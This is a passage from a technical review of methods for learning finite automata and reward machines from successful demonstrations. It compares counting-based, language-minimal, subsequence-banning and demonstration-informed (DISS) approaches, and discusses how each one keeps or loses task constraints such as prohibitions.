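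A smaller set of successes may not be enough for the counting rule to pick the intended automaton. The five successes in the characteristic sample (*co*, *cco*, *coc*, *coo* and *oco*) all have two or three events. A three-state automaton that looks only at the number of events, and rejects only traces of length 1, 4, 7 and so on, accepts all five. It accepts 13 traces of up to four events, while the intended automaton accepts 16, so the counting rule ranks it higher.

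The method can also preserve outright prohibitions. If the task forbids stepping on decorations, its complete DFA needs four states. With a limit of four states and a record of all 99 correct runs of up to six events, the counting rule keeps the prohibition even though no recorded run broke it. With a limit of three states, an automaton that handles coffee and office correctly has no state left for the violation, so it can still accept a delivery made after stepping on a decoration.

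Setting the limit therefore requires a rough estimate of how many states the task has, which the record doesn't provide. If the limit is too low, constraints disappear because the automaton has too few states to represent them. If it is too high, the learner needs many more successes to establish what the task allows, and until then it may forbid ordinary variations such as fetching a second coffee.

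### Experiments with small languages

Avellaneda and Petrenko's algorithm generates its own failure traces. It starts with none and uses a solver to find a DFA that accepts the successes. When it finds that one candidate's language lies inside another's, it adds a trace that only the larger language contains to the set of failures, which rules out the more permissive candidate.

Roy and colleagues point out that many of the DFAs this algorithm tries are no improvement on the previous one. Their own algorithm starts from the automaton that accepts everything. At each step, it uses the solver to look for a DFA with at most n states that accepts all the successes and whose language is a proper subset of the current automaton's. If the solver finds one, it becomes the current automaton. The search ends when no such DFA exists, because the current automaton is then language-minimal.

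They tested both algorithms on 28 random DFAs with 2 to 10 states, using about a thousand successes from each. The shrinking algorithm needed 0.14 times as many steps as the other on average, but took about as long to run (1.09 times) because each step gives the solver a harder problem.

Bordais and Neider prove that the counting version is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some DFA with at most n states accepts all the successes and no more than a given number of traces of up to 2n − 2 events. Their proof encodes a logic puzzle as a set of successes. The limit on accepted traces forces certain beginnings of traces into different states, and the limit on states forces others to share one. Any automaton that satisfies both limits gives a solution to the puzzle. They leave open whether it is easier to find an arbitrary language-minimal automaton.

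The counting version has one theoretical advantage. A learner can find the lowest count by repeatedly halving the range of possible counts, with one solver call each time. For three states and two events, five calls are enough. The best known bound for Roy and colleagues' algorithm grows exponentially with n.

In practice, the advantage disappeared. On the same 28 samples, Roy and colleagues' algorithm took at most about 20 steps and was much faster than Bordais and Neider's program, which minimised the count with an integer programming solver instead of the halving method. Counting was more useful for finding a good starting automaton. Bordais and Neider generated random arrangements of arrows and changed one arrow at a time to lower the count. The shrinking algorithm then started from the result instead of from the automaton that accepts everything. They tried this on ten samples where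 the original algorithm had taken at least 500 seconds. The shrinking stage alone was much faster on five samples, and the combined method was significantly faster on three. The better start didn't help on the other five.

These tests measured time and did not check whether the learned automata kept the constraints of the automata that generated the data. Roy and colleagues partly checked this for formulas of temporal logic, which can express rules such as "*a* never happens after *b*". They generated 10,000 successes from each of 12 common patterns and used two algorithms to look for a formula with a minimal language and a size of at most ten. In five of the 12 cases, the faster algorithm learned a formula that allowed nothing the true pattern forbids. The slower algorithm did so in three.

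In most cases, then, the learned formula still allowed something it shouldn't. But some of the patterns as written are larger than the size limit, each search had a time limit of 1,000 seconds, and the faster algorithm compared formulas only on short traces. So these results don't show what an exact search would find with a large enough size limit and enough time.

Another of their experiments shows how a small language can turn regularities in the data into rules. The program learned from simulated drone flights that had been sorted into three clusters of similar flights. It concluded that a drone "either always glides, or it never glides", and that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. The yaw rule might reflect how the drone turns, but the gliding rule could easily be a result of the sorting, and a monitor that enforced it would reject any flight that switches between powered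 flight and gliding.

### Banning sequences that the record lacks

Another way to limit an automaton is to check it against short pieces of the record. Jeppu, Melham and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Concise Models from Long Execution Traces*, developed such a method for hardware and software logs. Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepSynth*, use it to learn automata that guide a reinforcement learning agent. It works as follows:

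1. Cut the record into overlapping windows of w events, and keep one copy of each distinct window.
2. Starting with one state, search for an automaton that can follow every window and has at most one arrow per event from each state.
3. List every sequence of l consecutive events that the automaton can follow from any of its states. If some of them never occur in the record, ban them and search again.
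4. If no automaton of the current size is left, add a state.

Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, without the third step, a single state that allows everything would fit. The check adds states only when an automaton would otherwise allow a banned sequence, so the result is still the smallest automaton that passes. The parameter l controls how far the automaton generalises. Both groups use l = 2, so the check covers only pairs of consecutive events.

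In the earlier run *occoco*, the only missing pair at l = 2 is *oo*. The smallest automaton that passes has two states and forbids two office visits in a row, even though *coo* is a valid delivery. With l = 3, it also forbids three coffees in a row. With l = 6, the only six-event run it can follow is the recorded one. The automaton does not require coffee before the office at any of these settings, because the recorded run starts with an *o*.

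The method can't learn the whole coffee task for another reason as well. In Jeppu and colleagues' automata, every state accepts, and a run fails only if there is no arrow for its next event. Such an automaton can forbid an event at a particular point, but it can't require one to happen eventually. If it accepts *co*, it must also accept *c*, so it accepts a run in which the coffee never reaches the office as well as one in which it does.

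The method can preserve a prohibition if every violation contains a short sequence that the record lacks. If nobody in the record steps on a decoration, the automaton has no arrow for *d* and rejects every run that contains *d*. If the train's doors never open directly after it starts in any recorded run, l = 2 is enough to forbid this.

A constraint that links more distant events needs a larger l. Suppose the agent takes coffee through the hall to the office in one recorded run, and mail through the hall to the mail room in the other. With l = 2, the smallest automaton has four states and also lets the agent take coffee to the mail room, since "coffee, hall" and "hall, mail room" both occur in the record. With l = 3, the sequence "coffee, hall, mail room" is missing from the record, so the learner must keep the two routes separate, which takes six states. If the agent also had to take a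 lift between the hall and its destination, l = 3 would no longer be enough.

An automaton with a start state and one state for each kind of event always passes the check at l = 2, because its state shows which event came last and it can allow only the events that follow that one in the record. The search therefore never needs more states than this, however long the record is, and the check never requires the automaton to track anything earlier than the last event. A larger l allows constraints to span more events, but it slows the search and makes the automaton closer to a copy of the record.

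The added assumption is that the record contains every legitimate sequence of l events. Jeppu and colleagues describe several cases where it doesn't. Their model of a USB controller lacks some transitions that appear in Intel's data sheet, because either the emulator doesn't implement them or the test program never used them. In their tests of a serial port, they never managed to fill the queue. For the Linux scheduler, the first set of tests missed some states of a hand-drawn model, so they had to run an extra program to cover them.

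They see such gaps as useful, because a missing transition shows which behaviour the tests didn't exercise. In a task automaton, the same gap would be a restrictive error.

The automata can remain small even with the check. From a log of 259 USB events, the method learned an automaton with seven states, while the smallest one produced by state merging had 91. In Hasanbeig and colleagues' 22 reinforcement learning tests, the learned automaton had the same number of states as the true task automaton in 17 cases and more in the other five. So the check prevented the method from learning automata with too few states, although automata of the same size can still have different languages.

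These tests also use the automaton for a different purpose from a reward machine. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, an agent must climb ladders, cross a rope and avoid a skull to get a key, then open a door. The learner builds the automaton from everything the agent does while exploring, not only from successful runs. When the agent meets a new object, the learner adds it to the automaton, even if touching it was a mistake. Hasanbeig and colleagues say that bad actions can't be identified from the objects alone, so they rely on the game's own rewards for this.

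The agent reached the key and the door with about a hundredth of the training that earlier methods needed. But it made no progress without a bonus for reaching objects it hadn't yet reached in the current attempt. The experiment shows that the automaton is useful for exploration. It doesn't test whether the subsequence check would preserve a safety constraint if the automaton replaced the game's rewards.

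### Shortcuts that the expert didn't take

An expert's route can reveal a constraint without breaking it. If someone walks past the office to fetch coffee and then comes back, going to the office without coffee probably wouldn't have counted. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS), by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, uses such detours to construct the missing examples of failure.

It repeats three steps:

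1. Pick a small automaton that fits the current labels. At first there are none.
2. Use a planner to predict how an agent doing that task would behave, and find a point where the demonstration is surprising.
3. Generate a plausible run that leaves the demonstration at that point, give it the opposite label from the one the automaton gives it, and add it to the record.

The surprise of a demonstration is −ln p, where p is the probability that the planner assigns to it. The learner can lower the surprise by labelling some alternatives to the expert's choice as failures, which makes them less attractive. It can also label some possible outcomes of that choice as successes, which makes the choice look less risky.

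If the current automaton accepts any visit to the office, an agent doing that task would usually go straight there, so the expert's detour to the coffee machine is surprising. The learner generates the direct route, *o*, and labels it a failure. If the next automaton accepts any trace with at least one *c*, the detour makes sense, but the expert's walk to the office is now surprising, because an agent that already has its coffee would have no reason to go there rather than anywhere else. So the learner generates a run that ends with coffee but no office visit and labels it a failure too. The learner has now derived, from a successful demonstration, both of the failures needed in the earlier sections to preserve the coffee and office requirements.

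The learner still prefers small automata. It minimises the automaton's size plus the total surprise of the demonstrations, so a constraint survives only if it explains enough of the expert's behaviour to justify its extra states and arrows. By the size formula given earlier, forbidding decorations makes an automaton about a million times less likely before the learner sees any demonstrations. Suppose each detour around a decoration is 50 times more likely if decorations are forbidden. Three such detours would make the prohibition 125,000 times more likely, which is too little to offset that penalty, but four would make it 6.25 million times more likely, which is enough.

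### Two experiments with lava and water

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested DISS on the grid with lava, water, drying and recharging tiles described earlier. The grid is eight by eight, and at each step wind has a 1 in 32 chance of pushing the agent down. In one demonstration, the agent goes straight to a recharging tile. In the other, the wind pushes it into water, and it goes to a drying tile before heading for a recharging tile.

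In the first experiment, the learner received only the two complete demonstrations. In the second, it received only the beginning of the run with the water, along with the rules that the agent must recharge and avoid lava. It therefore had to find only the drying rule, and it found a likely automaton in fewer than six rounds. The best automaton in each experiment included this rule, although neither demonstration broke it.

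They compared DISS with two simpler methods. One listed automata from the smallest up and scored each by its size and the surprise of the demonstrations, without making up any failures. The other made up labelled runs but chose at random where they departed from the demonstration. In both experiments, DISS found likely automata in far fewer rounds than either method. This supports the diagnosis, since the first method also used the demonstrations and preferred small automata but had no failures to direct its search.

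The evidence is limited to one grid and one task, though. The score is the learner's own measure of how well an automaton explains the demonstrations, and it doesn't directly count the sequences an automaton wrongly accepts. For example, Lauffer and colleagues found that an automaton learned this way accepted a forbidden order of tiles.

Preparing the traces also ruled out some constraints or made them harder to learn before the search began. The researchers removed blank tiles and reduced repeated colours to one, which favours automata that don't count. These changes particularly helped the method with random departure points. But if a task required two separate visits to neighbouring tiles of the same colour, one visit and two would look the same in the traces.

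### When a detour has another explanation

DISS can preserve a constraint only if obeying it changes how the expert behaves. A decoration in a far corner doesn't affect the route, so DISS misses it, as trial and error usually does.

The method also assumes that the planner accurately models the expert's options and motives. If the expert avoids a corridor out of habit, or because of a wet floor missing from the planner's model, the learner may infer that the task forbids the corridor and produce an automaton that is too restrictive. More demonstrations by the same expert could make this worse, since each one repeats the unexplained detour.

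Even a correct model of the expert can mislead the learner if two actions have the same effect. Suppose the agent can enter the office by pressing either of two buttons, and the expert presses the left one. The learner treats the right button as an alternative that the expert rejected, generates a run that uses it, and labels that run a failure. But both buttons produce the same trace, so the successful demonstration is also labelled a failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn of this and propose treating actions as identical until some candidate task gives them different values. Their experiments assume that all actions are distinct.

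Researchers have also learned reward machines from behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) presents a method that learns from an optimal agent's choices, without access to any rewards or the machine's states. Shehab and colleagues' method also relies on how an optimal agent acts after different histories, and they add a version that chooses which recorded runs to extend and requests the extensions.

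Questions of this kind could reveal constraints that a careful demonstration never tests. Once an agent has broken a vase and knows it can no longer earn a reward, it has no reason to fetch coffee. If someone can show the learner how the agent behaves at that point, the learner could use the agent's indifference to distinguish the state after a broken vase from the normal start.
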